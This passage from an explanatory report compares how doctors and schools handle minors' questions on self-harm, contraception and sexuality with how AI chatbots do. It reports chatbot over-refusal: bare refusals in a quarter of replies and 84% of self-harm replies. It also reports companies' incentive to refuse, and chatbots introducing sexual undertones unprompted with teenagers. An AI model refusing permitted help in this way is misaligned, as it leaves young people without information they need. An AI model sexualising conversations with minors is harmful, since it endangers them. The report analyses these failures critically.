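Questions between these extremes are harder. Suppose that explaining to the 15-year-old why self-harm brings relief has a 1 in 20,000 chance of contributing to serious harm and a 1 in 5 chance of helping. The expected harm is 0.5 and the expected benefit is 0.2, so the system should not answer if refusing is harmless. But if refusing carries the same 1 in 20,000 chance of serious harm, the expected loss from refusing is 0.7, including the 0.2 in lost benefit, and answering is better. The decision depends on *s*, which nobody has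 measured.

People can also dispute the size of the harm, because weighing a death against many small benefits is a moral judgement. Experts may not settle the dispute. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that experts who rate the safety of AI replies on mental health disagree because they hold different professional philosophies. Averaging their ratings can produce a compromise that none of them would defend.

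Companies also have a legal incentive to refuse. Van Meter and colleagues argue that companies that use stock replies put their legal liability ahead of public health. They note that American law protects search engines from liability for what other people publish, but a company could be liable for text its own model writes. A family can take the transcript of a harmful answer to court, but if a refusal sends a girl to a worse website, her family may never learn that she asked the chatbot first. A company that considers only its own legal risk will therefore tend to treat *s* as zero and refuse the questions for which that assumption matters most.

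## How clinicians decide what to tell a minor

Before answering a teenager's worrying question, a doctor can find out who the patient is, why she is asking and what is going on at home. The doctor also starts from a presumption that she should be told. *The Hospitalized Adolescent* (Breuner, Alderman and Jewell, 2023) reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) discourages withholding medical information from competent adolescents in nearly all circumstances. The harder decisions are usually about treatment and who else should know.

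### A consultation, step by step

Suppose the 15-year-old who feels better after hurting herself asks a doctor whether that is normal, and her mother has come with her.

The doctor first needs to see the patient alone. The American Academy of Pediatrics' guidelines recommend that patients start having confidential one-on-one time with their doctor in early adolescence (*Adolescent Confidentiality and Privacy*). If every teenager gets this time, asking for it doesn't signal to a parent that something is wrong. *Providing Confidential Care for Adolescents*, a guide for family doctors, suggests telling parents that the visit gives teenagers practice in looking after their own health. Parents typically see the benefits but worry about missing something important.

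Once they are alone, the doctor explains conditional confidentiality, a promise to keep what a minor says private unless someone is at serious risk. The doctor might say, "What you tell me stays between us, unless I think you or someone else is in serious danger. If that happens, I'll try to talk to you before I tell anyone." The doctor has to explain this before asking questions, because the girl cannot take back what she has said if she learns afterward that the doctor may pass it on.

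The doctor then conducts a structured interview known as HEADSS, or HEADSSS in the longer version that Breuner and colleagues use. The letters stand for home, education, activity, drug use, sexuality, suicide, and safety or risk of violence. Home and school are good topics to start with because they are easier to talk about than sex or suicide. The answers also help the doctor judge whether it is safe to suggest talking to a parent. If a girl goes quiet when the doctor mentions her stepfather, for example, the doctor has reason to ask more.

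The doctor then asks directly about suicide. One common tool is the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), a screen from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Its four yes-or-no questions cover wishing to be dead, feeling that her family would be better off without her, recent thoughts of suicide, and any past attempt. If she answers yes to any of them, the doctor asks a fifth question, whether she is having thoughts of suicide now. If she is, she needs a full assessment immediately, and someone should stay with her until she gets it. If she isn't, a shorter assessment can establish what help she needs. Doctors can use the screen to identify who needs a longer conversation, but not to predict who will attempt suicide.

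If she has had suicidal thoughts, she and the doctor can write a safety plan together. She will probably need an adult's help with the part about making her surroundings safer, which gives the doctor a practical reason to suggest involving her mother.

The last decision is whether to tell a parent if the girl does not agree. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, sets out the rules in *0–18 years*. Doctors should disclose information without consent if this is necessary to protect a young person from death or serious harm. The GMC gives self-harm as an example of behaviour that might carry such a risk, so the doctor has to judge how serious the risk is. Before telling anyone, the doctor should normally explain what they plan to say and why, ask for the girl's consent if she is competent to give it, and consider her reasons if she refuses. They should record the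 reasons for their decision, whether or not they disclose.

If the 15-year-old has no suicidal thoughts, has only minor injuries and agrees to come back next week, the doctor might keep what she said confidential and encourage her to tell her mother herself. If she might act on suicidal thoughts that night, the doctor has to tell someone who can keep her safe. If her stepfather is hurting her, the doctor may have to call social services before contacting anyone at home. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, tells professionals always to share child protection concerns with the relevant agencies, even when the child asks them not to.

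Parents can also learn confidential information from a minor's medical records. American rules against "information blocking" restrict when health services may withhold electronic records. Breuner and colleagues recommend putting notes on confidential discussions in a part of the record that parents cannot see.

### What the promise of confidentiality achieves

Teenagers seem more willing to talk to a doctor who promises confidentiality. Ford and colleagues tested this in *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), a randomized trial with 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised conditional confidentiality, or did not mention confidentiality.

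Among students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information about sexuality, drugs or mental health, and 67% were willing to return to that doctor. Among those who heard neither, the figures were 39% and 53%.

Adding conditions to the promise reduced its benefit. Of the students who heard the unconditional promise, 72% would return, compared with 62% of those who heard the conditional one. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the advantage of the conditional promise over saying nothing about confidentiality at 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 19). The conditional promise, though more honest, may therefore help only a little. But a doctor who promises unconditional secrecy will have to break that promise if a patient is in serious danger, and the trial did not measure how that affects trust.

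The students were also reacting to a recording of a fictional visit and reporting what they would do. Even after hearing a promise of confidentiality, more than half were unwilling to disclose sensitive information. *A Matter of Trust*, a paper on confidentiality in young people's mental health care, cites research by Zucker and colleagues in which most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

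### Gillick and the 14-year-old who wants contraception

English law on what doctors may do for under-16s without their parents comes largely from a dispute about contraception. In 1980 the British health department issued guidance that let doctors prescribe contraception to a girl under 16, in exceptional cases, without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She lost in the High Court, won in the Court of Appeal, and lost three to two in the House of Lords (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985).

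Lord Scarman, one of the majority, said that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence to understand fully what is proposed" (quoted in O&G Magazine). Lawyers call this general test Gillick competence. Lord Fraser gave five specific conditions for contraception, now known as the Fraser guidelines. The GMC still uses them in nearly the same words and has extended them to abortion and sexually transmitted infections.

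Take a 14-year-old in England who asks her doctor whether she can get contraception without her parents knowing. The doctor could reply: "Often, yes. I'd like you to think about telling them, but I won't tell them unless I'm worried about your safety. Can I ask you a few questions first?" The doctor may then go ahead if all five conditions hold:

1. **She understands the advice and its implications.** The doctor explains how the method works, its possible side effects and whether it protects against infection, then asks her to explain this back. A girl who only nods has not shown that she understands.
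2. **The doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them.** The doctor has to try, and her reasons matter. If she expects her parents to be disappointed, the doctor might help her plan the conversation. If she expects her father to hit her, the doctor has a child protection concern.
3. **She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.** Lord Fraser expected the doctor to consider whether the patient would act on advice to abstain. A girl who is unsure whether she wants sex may need help to say no to her boyfriend more than she needs a prescription.
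4. **Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without it.** For a 14-year-old who is already having sex, an unwanted pregnancy would usually be harm enough.
5. **Her best interests require the doctor to help her without her parents' consent.** This covers anything the other conditions missed, and it concerns this girl, not 14-year-olds in general.

The doctor also needs to know whether the relationship is abusive. The GMC's warning signs include force, pressure, payment, a partner in a position of trust, and a big difference in age or power. The doctor would not normally break the girl's confidence over a 15-year-old boyfriend, but would if the partner were 24 or her sports coach. The doctor should usually share information about any sexual activity involving a child under 13, because the law treats children that young as unable to consent to sex. The girl may stop trusting a doctor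 who asks for her partner's name, so the GMC advises weighing that risk against the benefit of knowing.

Doctors can get advice without identifying the patient. *Request for contraception from patient under 16*, published by the MDU, which supports doctors in legal and ethical disputes, describes a case in which an MDU adviser suggested that the doctor talk to the local child safeguarding doctor. If the patient had not agreed to be identified, the doctor could discuss the case without naming her.

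The consultation normally stays confidential even if the doctor decides not to prescribe, so the girl risks little by asking.

### The same question in the United States

An American doctor would first need to know which state the girl was in. Felix, Sobel and Salganicoff (2025), in *Minors' Ability to Consent to Contraception and Abortion Services*, counted 24 states and the District of Columbia where minors of any age can consent to contraception. Another 12 states explicitly allow it in certain circumstances, nine have no explicit law, and five require a parent's consent except for over-the-counter products.

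States set different conditions for when minors can consent to contraceptive services. According to the Guttmacher Institute's *Minors' Access to Contraceptive Services* (2026), Delaware allows minors to consent from age 12 and Hawaii from 14, while Kansas allows minors "deemed mature" to consent. The Kansas rule resembles the mature-minor doctrine, which courts in some states have recognised. It lets a minor who understands a treatment well enough consent to it even if no statute gives her that right. The doctrine is similar to Gillick competence, but doctors cannot rely on it in every state.

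The 14-year-old could therefore get a prescription without a parent's consent in Delaware or Hawaii but not in Texas, where she could still buy condoms or an over-the-counter pill if she could afford it. Even where the law lets her decide, her parents might find out, because insurers send the policyholder, typically a parent, a summary of the services used. An accurate answer to her question therefore has to cover confidentiality as well as consent.

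Several states have recently changed their rules or tried to:

- **Texas.** Clinics funded by Title X, the federal family planning programme, used to provide contraception to minors confidentially in every state. After a court ruling in December 2022, those in Texas began requiring parental consent.
- **Tennessee.** A 2024 law gave parents the exclusive right to consent to their children's medical care, except where another statute lets minors decide. Such a statute already covered birth control, but public clinics stopped providing it to minors without parental consent in July and resumed only in September, after officials had clarified the exception.
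- **Connecticut.** A 2025 law lets minors consent to contraceptive counselling and other reproductive care, and bars providers from telling parents without the minor's express consent, according to NFPRHA (2025), an association of family planning providers.
- **Florida.** A 2026 bill would have removed or limited minors' right to consent to several kinds of care. One current provision lets people aged 13 and over get crisis counselling without a parent's consent. The bill would have left them only immediate on-site help from mobile crisis teams, according to WLRN (2026). The House version died in March, as the Florida Senate's record of the bill shows.

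The Tennessee clinics turned patients away for about two months because they misread a law that still allowed them to help. A company writing rules for a chatbot used in 50 states could easily make the same mistake on a larger scale.

### What happens when parents have to know

Many girls say they would avoid or delay sexual health care if clinics had to tell their parents. Reddy and colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at all 33 Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services* (2002). If the clinics had to tell parents about requests for prescribed contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using at least some sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Eleven percent said they would stop or delay testing or treatment for these infections,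 even though the survey made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives.

The results of a larger national survey seem more reassuring. Jones and colleagues questioned 1,526 girls at 79 clinics in 2003 and 2004, according to a summary by the Guttmacher Institute. The main figure was again 59%, but here it was the share who would still go to a clinic for contraception if the law required it to notify their parents. Sixty percent had a parent who already knew about their visits. Compared with these girls, those whose parents did not know had about one-tenth the odds of continuing to attend. A notification law would therefore make little difference to girls whose parents already knew but could drive away many of the others. Only 1% said that their sole response would be to stop having sex.

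Both surveys asked girls who were already at a clinic what they would do under a hypothetical law. Evidence of actual behaviour has since come from Texas. *Parental Consent Rule Tied to Fewer Texas Minors at Title X Clinics* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises a November 2026 study by Ralph, Sierra and White of 153 Title X health centres before and after the consent rule. The number of patients under 18 fell by 11.4%, from 11,496 in 2022 to 10,191 in 2023. The number of 18-year-old patients, whom the rule did not affect, rose by 1.1%.

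After statistical modelling, the change among minors was 9% lower than among 18-year-olds, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to an 18% relative fall. This was just short of statistical significance. The effect looks much smaller than Reddy's 59%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Reddy's includes girls who would only delay a test, while the Texas study counted patients who stopped coming for any reason.

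The fall was steeper among patients aged 13 (29.1%) than among those aged 17 (7.8%), and among patients with limited English (22.2%) than among those proficient in it (7.7%). Supporters of the rule might see the result for 13-year-olds as a success, since parents have the strongest claim to know when the child is that young. The study doesn't show whether these children told a parent, had sex without contraception or went elsewhere, and it has no data on pregnancies or infections.

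### Age and the ability to decide

Gillick competence depends on the decision as well as the child, so a girl may understand enough to consent to a contraceptive pill but not to a complicated operation. MDDUS's *Age of consent* quotes the GMC as saying that, to consent, a young person must be able to "understand, retain, use and weigh" the information and communicate a decision. Doctors can check this by asking the patient to explain the options and what might happen if she did nothing.

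Research gives a rough idea of when these abilities mature. In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) studied more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On average, adolescents reasoned as well as adults by about 16, but did not reach psychosocial maturity until their twenties, according to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*. Psychosocial maturity includes controlling impulses, thinking about the future and resisting pressure from friends.

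Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law can reasonably set a lower age for decisions that depend mainly on reasoning than for decisions that depend heavily on self-control. Their study compared people of different ages at one time instead of following them as they grew up. Its averages also cannot show whether a particular 14-year-old understands a particular treatment, so a doctor still has to ask her.

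Decisions in a planned medical appointment depend mostly on a minor's ability to reason, because the doctor can slow the conversation down, let her go home and think, and see her again next week. Self-control matters more when a teenager messages a chatbot at midnight after a fight with her boyfriend. She may fully understand an answer and still act on it rashly, so her ability to reason does not by itself show that every kind of information is safe for her.

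### The parental-rights objection

Parents have a serious case for being told. They usually know their daughter far better than a doctor who sees her for a few minutes, and they must deal with the consequences of a bad decision. According to an analysis from the Florida Legislature, state law treats directing a child's upbringing, education and health care as a fundamental right, which the state may not infringe without a compelling interest. When the Court of Appeal ruled for Gillick, Lord Justice Parker called it "singularly unattractive and impracticable" to judge each child's understanding separately instead of using a fixed age.

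Lord Fraser agreed that parents are nearly always the best judges of a child's welfare, and that it should be "most unusual" for a doctor to advise on contraception without their knowledge. But he held that parental rights exist for the child's benefit and shrink as the child grows up, so parents cannot have an absolute veto. Some girls would not see a doctor if their parents had to know, and would then risk pregnancy and infection. He also expected the profession to discipline any doctor who ignored parents' wishes merely for convenience.

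The evidence supports Lord Fraser's reply more than it supports the objection. Most girls in the national survey already had a parent who knew, and those who didn't were the most likely to stay away if the law changed. Still, some parents who never found out would have helped, and none of these studies measured how many. Encouraging a girl to tell her parents, without forcing her, seems a reasonable way to make sure fewer girls miss that help.

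The objection is also weaker for general information than for treatment. Parents can refuse consent to a prescription, but they cannot stop a health service from publishing a leaflet about contraception. A dispute over an Idaho law suggests that American courts may draw a similar line. The law makes it a crime to help a minor get an abortion in another state without parental consent. Felix and colleagues report that in December 2024 a federal appeals court let most of the law take effect while the case continued, but blocked the part that would have stopped people from giving minors accurate information about abortion. English law separates the two less neatly, because the Fraser guidelines cover a doctor's advice as well as treatment. Explaining those guidelines to a 14-year-old is still much closer to handing her a leaflet than to writing her a prescription.

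### What a chatbot lacks

A chatbot can copy some of this method by asking open questions, asking directly about suicide, checking that a teenager has understood, and encouraging her to tell someone. But a text chatbot cannot see an injury, hear a change in her voice or notice that she has stopped making eye contact. It also can't ask her mother to leave the room, and her boyfriend may be reading the screen beside her.

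A chatbot may also be unable to confirm who the 14-year-old is. Her legal position depends on her age and where she lives, and the chatbot often has only her word for both. It can at least ask for her state or country before describing the law. Doctors sometimes get false answers too, but they can usually compare what a patient says with her medical history and what they see in person.

A colleague can read in the doctor's notes what the girl disclosed last month and why the doctor kept it private. A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, but her next doctor will not normally see them, and nobody has recorded a professional judgement about the risk. The chatbot also cannot honestly promise conditional confidentiality as the doctor can, because it does not control who at the company, in her family or in a later lawsuit will read the chat.

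Most chatbots also cannot examine her, prescribe, arrange an urgent assessment or call social services. Some can act by automatically alerting her parents, but this is dangerous if a parent is hurting her.

Finally, a doctor is personally accountable for the decision and can lose the right to practise over it. A chatbot isn't licensed, and a family can usually sue the company that runs it only after someone has come to harm.

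The GMC also requires doctors who will not give certain advice because of their beliefs to explain this to the patient and tell her she has the right to see another doctor. If a young person may struggle to arrange that herself, they must make sure a suitably qualified colleague takes over as quickly as possible. A chatbot that refuses to discuss contraception and suggests "a trusted adult" does much less. It cannot refer her to a colleague, but it could tell her which local clinics see people her age and what they will keep private.

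## How schools match sex education to age

Sex education curricula are the most detailed attempts so far to match information to age, because a teacher with 30 pupils has to decide in advance what most children their age are ready to hear, and some of their parents will disagree. A doctor talking to one girl can find out what she understands before answering her.

### Three ways of grading information

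In 2018 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, published technical guidance on sexuality education with the UN's population fund (UNFPA) and other UN bodies. The guidance sorts learning objectives into four age bands: 5 to 8, 9 to 12, 12 to 15, and 15 to 18 or over. Some bands overlap because many classes mix ages. The curriculum is a "spiral", in which pupils return to the same topics every few years and learn more each time. UNESCO calls the objectives illustrative and expects each country to adapt them to pupils' lives, but not to change them because the topics embarrass adults.

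The United States has no national curriculum, so states and school districts choose their own. Many use the National Sex Education Standards, which three sex education organisations published in 2012 and revised in 2020. The standards list what pupils should know by the end of certain grades in seven areas, including consent, puberty, sexual orientation and gender identity. According to *Three Decades of Research* (Goldfarb and Lieberman, 2021), more than 40% of districts may have adopted them.

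Since September 2026, schools in England have had to take account of the Department for Education's guidance, *Relationships Education, Relationships and Sex Education (RSE) and Health Education* (2025), and they need a good reason to depart from it. The guidance divides content between primary school, up to age 11, and secondary school. The government dropped a plan to set age limits for certain topics, according to The Key's *Need-to-know* (2025), so schools mostly decide when to teach each topic within those two stages.

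These frameworks agree more on the order of topics than on the exact ages. UNESCO's objectives for ages 9 to 12 include how to use a condom, while England leaves contraception to secondary school. The age bands are judgements about what most children can understand and will soon need, and no experiment has established where the boundaries should be.

### "How are babies made?"

A teacher following UNESCO's bands might answer the same question in three ways.

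A teacher might tell a 6-year-old, "A baby starts when a tiny egg from a woman's body joins with a tiny sperm from a man's body. The baby grows inside the woman, in a place called the uterus, for about nine months."

**At 10:** "When a man and a woman have sexual intercourse, sperm pass from his body into hers. If a sperm joins with an egg, and the egg settles in her uterus, a pregnancy can begin. That doesn't happen every time. Doctors can also help an egg and a sperm join. Sex is for adults, and nobody should involve a child in it."

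At 14, the answer might be, "Is there a part you're unsure about? Pregnancy can happen the first time two people have sex. Contraception makes it much less likely, and condoms also reduce the risk of infection. You never have to have sex because a partner wants to. The age of consent here is 16. The school nurse can tell you which clinics see people your age."

The answer at each age is true, so later teachers can add to it without correcting it. A 6-year-old probably wants to know where babies come from and may be satisfied with two sentences. A 10-year-old is close to puberty and can follow an explanation with several steps. A 14-year-old may soon have to decide whether to have sex, or may already have decided, so the answer covers choices, the law and where to get help.

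Primary teachers in England have less freedom than these examples suggest. The Department for Education recommends sex education in the last two years of primary school but does not require it. If a parent asks to withdraw a child from it, a primary head teacher must grant the request, but parents cannot withdraw children from science lessons on puberty or reproduction. In secondary school, the head can refuse in exceptional circumstances, and pupils can opt back in from three terms before they turn 16.

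A 10-year-old who has been withdrawn from sex education can still ask about it in class. Each school's policy must explain how teachers will respond, which may include suggesting that she ask a parent or another trusted adult. The department warns that children whose questions go unanswered may turn to unsuitable sources, including online ones, though it gives no figures on how often this happens. People raise the same concern about chatbots that refuse to answer.

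### Suicide and self-harm in English classrooms

The PSHE Association's *Is suicide prevention now on the curriculum?* explains that schools in England do not have to teach about suicide, but must consider how to address its prevention safely. Much of this work starts in primary school and never mentions suicide, because it teaches pupils to name emotions, cope with loneliness and bullying, and know whom to tell.

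The Department for Education expects schools to consult mental health professionals and train staff before teachers discuss suicide directly with secondary pupils. Teachers should use plain, accurate language and avoid describing methods, giving instructions or showing emotive images or videos. Schools should also consider pupils' maturity and experiences, and parents' views. They can choose whether to teach about self-harm and eating disorders, and similar precautions apply.

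Pupils also learn that worry and low mood are normal and not in themselves signs of a mental health condition. Secondary teachers cover anxiety and depression but should not encourage pupils to label ordinary feelings as illness. Foulkes and Andrews raised a similar concern about awareness campaigns.

These precautions apply to whole-class lessons. If the 15-year-old who self-harms asked her teacher about it after a lesson, the teacher would have to follow the school's safeguarding procedures rather than wait until the class was due to cover the topic.

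### What sex education changes

UNESCO's guidance reports that sex education does not increase sexual activity, risk-taking or infection rates, although many parents fear it will encourage children to have sex. The guidance draws on two reviews that UNESCO commissioned, one of 87 studies and a later one of 22 systematic reviews and 77 randomized trials. Nearly all the programmes increased knowledge, and some led pupils to start having sex later, have fewer partners or use contraception more.

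The evidence on pregnancy and sexually transmitted infections is weaker. Few good trials have measured either, many followed pupils for only about a year, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. UNESCO accepts that these limits make it hard to say how large the benefits are. A 2016 Cochrane review of school trials found that teaching alone had no clear effect on either. A pupil may know what to do and still be unable to get contraception, or be afraid to ask a partner to use it.

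UNESCO concludes that programmes promoting only abstinence do not delay sex or reduce the number of partners, while programmes that encourage delay and also explain contraception can work. In 2007 the research firm Mathematica reported on a large American trial of four federally funded abstinence programmes. Pupils who took the programmes were no more likely to abstain than those who did not, and pupils in both groups who had sex had started at the same average age.

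A well-known 2010 trial complicates this conclusion. Jemmott and colleagues reported that an abstinence-only course for Black pupils aged about 12 reduced the share who began having sex over the next two years. The course encouraged pupils to wait until they were ready, rather than specifically until marriage. Advice to wait can evidently work for some young adolescents, but it leaves those who don't wait without information they need.

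To study other outcomes, Goldfarb and Lieberman set aside 179 studies that dealt only with pregnancy and disease, added research from outside the United States, and ended up with 80 papers. Some of the strongest results concern violence between dating partners. At schools that taught Safe Dates, an American programme for pupils aged about 13 and 14, pupils reported committing 60% less sexual and 60% less physical violence against a current partner than pupils at comparison schools. These are pupils' own reports, and some may have learned what they were supposed to say.

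Primary-school programmes on sexual abuse teach children that their bodies belong to them and that some secrets are unsafe, and commonly have them name someone they could report abuse to. Children who took them generally knew more about abuse and protected themselves better in role-played situations. In a randomized study at 21 American schools, the gains lasted a year and the children did not become more anxious. In a group of children already known to have been abused, those who had taken a programme were more likely to disclose it.

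A child who responds well in a role-play may not be able to do the same when the adult is a relative, and the review gives no evidence that the lessons reduced abuse. But disclosure is worthwhile in itself, because adults have to know about abuse before they can stop it.

Goldfarb and Lieberman concluded that their findings strengthen the case for adopting the National Sex Education Standards. The partnership behind those standards helped define the review's scope and commented on a draft, which is a reason for some caution. The 80 papers also range from randomized trials to class discussions with two dozen children. The results on dating violence and abuse prevention come from the better studies, so they deserve more confidence than the review's broadest claims.

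The most useful finding for a chatbot is that accurate teaching does not seem to lead pupils to have sex earlier. Whether a single reply helps is less clear, because the successful programmes ran over several lessons and let pupils practise what they learned.

### Questions about orientation and gender identity

Suppose a 14-year-old girl has a crush on another girl and asks a teacher if this means she is gay. The teacher might say, "It might. Some girls who have a crush on a girl are gay or bisexual, and some aren't. You don't have to pick a word for it now, and you can choose whom to tell and when." This answers her question without deciding for her whether she is gay, and it doesn't send her to her parents before anyone knows how they would react.

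The Department for Education strongly encourages primary schools to include same-sex parents when they teach about families. Secondary schools should cover same-sex relationships throughout the course rather than in one separate lesson, and make sure facts about sexual health are relevant to gay and bisexual pupils too.

Its approach to gender identity is more cautious. Schools should teach the law on biological sex and gender reassignment, and make clear that the law protects transgender people from discrimination. They should not teach as fact that everyone has a gender identity, or suggest that social transition (living as another gender, for example by changing name and pronouns) is a simple solution to distress. The American standards, by contrast, make gender identity and expression one of their seven areas.

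A boy who asks a chatbot "Am I trans?" could therefore get a different answer depending on which framework its developers had in mind. Under either framework, a reasonable reply would tell him that people feel uncomfortable with their bodies or with what others expect of boys for many reasons, that he doesn't need to decide tonight, and that he deserves respect whatever he concludes. It would also ask how he is coping, since he may be distressed about something that a definition of "trans" would not address.

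Sex education that includes gay and transgender people tends to be associated with better wellbeing. Goldfarb and Lieberman describe a study of about 47,000 American high-school students in 11 states. Where sex education was inclusive, students overall reported fewer suicidal thoughts and plans, and gay and bisexual students reported less bullying. In a survey of 1,232 students in California, those at schools with inclusive lessons felt safer.

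Goldfarb and Lieberman attribute the Californian results to the lessons, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot show cause. Schools that choose inclusive lessons may already be friendlier, with more tolerant parents and stricter rules on bullying. A Dutch study is somewhat stronger because it surveyed 601 pupils at six schools three times. More extensive teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity predicted less name-calling, and girls became more willing to step in when they heard it. The most likely benefit of these lessons is therefore that classmates behave better. A private answer from a chatbot cannot change how classmates behave, but it may still make a pupil feel less alone.

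### Whether identity spreads among friends

Some parents fear that a transgender identity can spread through a group of friends, much as self-harm sometimes does. The best-known source for this idea is a 2018 paper by Lisa Littman, then a researcher at Brown University. She surveyed parents who believed their teenage or young adult children had suddenly developed gender dysphoria (distress about a mismatch between a person's sex and sense of gender). Many of the parents said their child had spent more time online beforehand, or had friends who came out as transgender around the same time. Littman suggested social influence might contribute and called the pattern "rapid-onset gender dysphoria".

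Littman recruited parents through websites where many were sceptical of their children's transgender identity, and she did not question the children. A change that looks sudden to a parent may follow years of private thought. Teenagers who feel different may also seek each other out, which would produce clusters of transgender friends without any of them influencing the others. After criticism, the journal reviewed the paper and in 2019 published a correction that left the main results in place but made clearer that they were parents' reports and that "rapid-onset gender dysphoria" was not a diagnosis.

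Later studies looked for the pattern in data from young people themselves. In 2022, Bauer and colleagues examined adolescents attending Canadian gender clinics. If the hypothesis were right, those who had recently realised they were transgender should have had, for example, worse mental health or more support from transgender friends online than the others. They generally did not. Turban and colleagues, also in 2022, thought social contagion would produce a rising share of transgender pupils and an excess of those born female. They found neither in American school surveys from 2017 and 2019. Critics objected that the survey's question about sex was ambiguous, so some transgender pupils may have answered with their gender.

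Friends influence most things in adolescence, and neither study rules out that they sometimes influence how a teenager understands herself. But Littman's survey cannot show that friends cause gender dysphoria, and it gives even less reason to think that a factual answer to a teenager's question would cause it.

### The parents in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*

Some parents object to these lessons on religious grounds, regardless of how the lessons affect wellbeing. In 2022 the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to English lessons in its elementary schools. At first parents could have their children excused, but the board ended that option in 2023, partly because it had become hard to manage. Muslim and Christian parents then sued.

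In June 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled for the parents, six to three. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, relied on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 decision that let Amish parents withdraw their children from high school. He reasoned that the right to practise a religion includes the right to guide a child's religious upbringing. In his view, the books went beyond making children aware that gay people exist and presented same-sex marriage as something to celebrate, and young children tend to accept what a teacher tells them.

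The board therefore needed a very strong reason to refuse opt-outs. The majority ruled that disruption was not a strong enough reason, since the board already excused pupils from other lessons, including sex education. It ordered the board to notify parents and let them withdraw their children while the case continued.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that exposure to ideas that conflict with a family's faith does not by itself burden its religion. She also warned that schools could not realistically give notice of every lesson that might offend someone, and that they might drop the books to avoid trouble.

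The ruling lets parents take a child out of a lesson but does not forbid the lesson. It binds public schools, not private companies, and a child who asks a chatbot what "gay" means is not in a compulsory class. Still, the majority's concern about young children and authority partly applies to chatbots, since a 7-year-old may trust a chatbot as much as a teacher. It would be safer for the chatbot to explain that some men fall in love with men and some women with women, and that they deserve kindness, than to tell the child which religious view of marriage is correct.

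Parents in England have a narrower right. They can ask to withdraw their children from sex education but not from relationships education, where a teacher may mention that a classmate has two mothers.

### Education, sexual content and signs of abuse

Teachers separate education from sexual content by how they discuss a topic rather than by the topic itself. The Department for Education wants primary pupils to know the correct names for private parts of the body, because a child who doesn't know them may be unable to report abuse. It expects schools to teach about abuse and the sharing of sexual images without describing any sexual activity in detail. A teacher can explain how an infection spreads or what consent means, but has no reason to describe a sexual act vividly, talk about their own sexual experience or ask about a pupil's.

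Teachers also use distancing techniques. They might discuss what a character in a story should do about a pushy boyfriend, so that pupils don't have to talk about their own experiences. Question boxes let pupils ask anonymously and give the teacher time to think. A chatbot can create similar distance by answering in general terms, and it already offers some of the privacy of a question box. Sexual roleplay with a minor is not education, however the user frames it, and a word filter cannot distinguish between the two.

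Sometimes a question suggests that a child has been abused. A 9-year-old might ask whether it is all right for a grown-up to tell you to keep it secret when someone touches you. A teacher could reply: "No, a grown-up shouldn't ask you to do that, and if it happens it's never the child's fault. I'm glad you asked me. I can't keep this just between us, because I need to talk to the person here whose job is to keep children safe."

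The teacher then goes straight to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, and tells only people who need to know. Staff must never promise to keep a report of abuse secret. Finding out whether the abuse took place is not the teacher's job, and pressing the child for details could distress her or confuse a later investigation.

A chatbot can give the first half of that reply, but it has no safeguarding lead nearby, so it matters a great deal which adult it recommends. When Arif and colleagues tested questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, only 31% of replies explicitly recommended someone outside the family or an adult who was not implicated.

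### How chatbots handle the same questions

Arif and colleagues also use "How are babies made?" to illustrate how a medically accurate answer can be wrong for a young child if it includes adult detail. They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask about ten subjects, including sex and personal boundaries, and put them to 13 models. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitability for the child's age and emotional support.

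When nothing showed that a child was asking, the models averaged between 2.7 and 3.3. Scores rose when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and again when the instructions gave the age range. Every model then scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. Models can evidently do much of what UNESCO's age bands require of a teacher, provided someone tells them which band applies.

The scoring model rated 88% of replies in the first condition as wrong for the child's stage of development, which is less damning than it looks because the models were given no sign that a child was asking. The 25% of replies that were refusals without any guidance are more troubling, since that would be a poor reply at any age. On questions about self-harm and mental health, 84% of replies were refusals of this kind. Only 3.4% of all replies in the first condition contained factual errors, but this rose to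 7.6% when the wording hinted at a child, perhaps because simplifying an explanation makes it easier to get wrong.

Except for the self-harm figure, these percentages combine all ten subjects, so they do not give an error rate for sex alone. The scoring model was also the strictest of the seven the researchers compared. It gave credit for directing children to a safe adult, which suits an 8-year-old better than a 16-year-old who wants to know whether she can catch an infection from kissing.

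Follow-up questions make the task harder. In one simulated conversation, a child hears older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase, asks what it means, and keeps asking innocent questions that push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuited to her age. Across all the simulated conversations, the quality of replies fell by up to nearly one point on the five-point scale. A teacher would probably realise by the third question that it was time to say, "That's a word about sex, and it isn't a kind thing to call someone," and explain no further.

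Chatbots can also introduce sexual content that nobody asked for. In *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 344 conversations from 15 Americans aged 13 to 21 who had used ChatGPT, Character.ai and other services. As they read the conversations, the researchers had to add risk categories to their list, including chatbots that introduced sexual undertones unprompted and chatbots that escalated when the user did.

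Existing safety filters were poor at catching the risks on that list. The researchers tested five on real and invented conversations, using a score that is 1 when a filter finds every risky exchange and raises no false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.09, and the best filter scored 0.73. These tools target more obvious harms, such as abusive language, so a low score partly reflects a different definition of risk.

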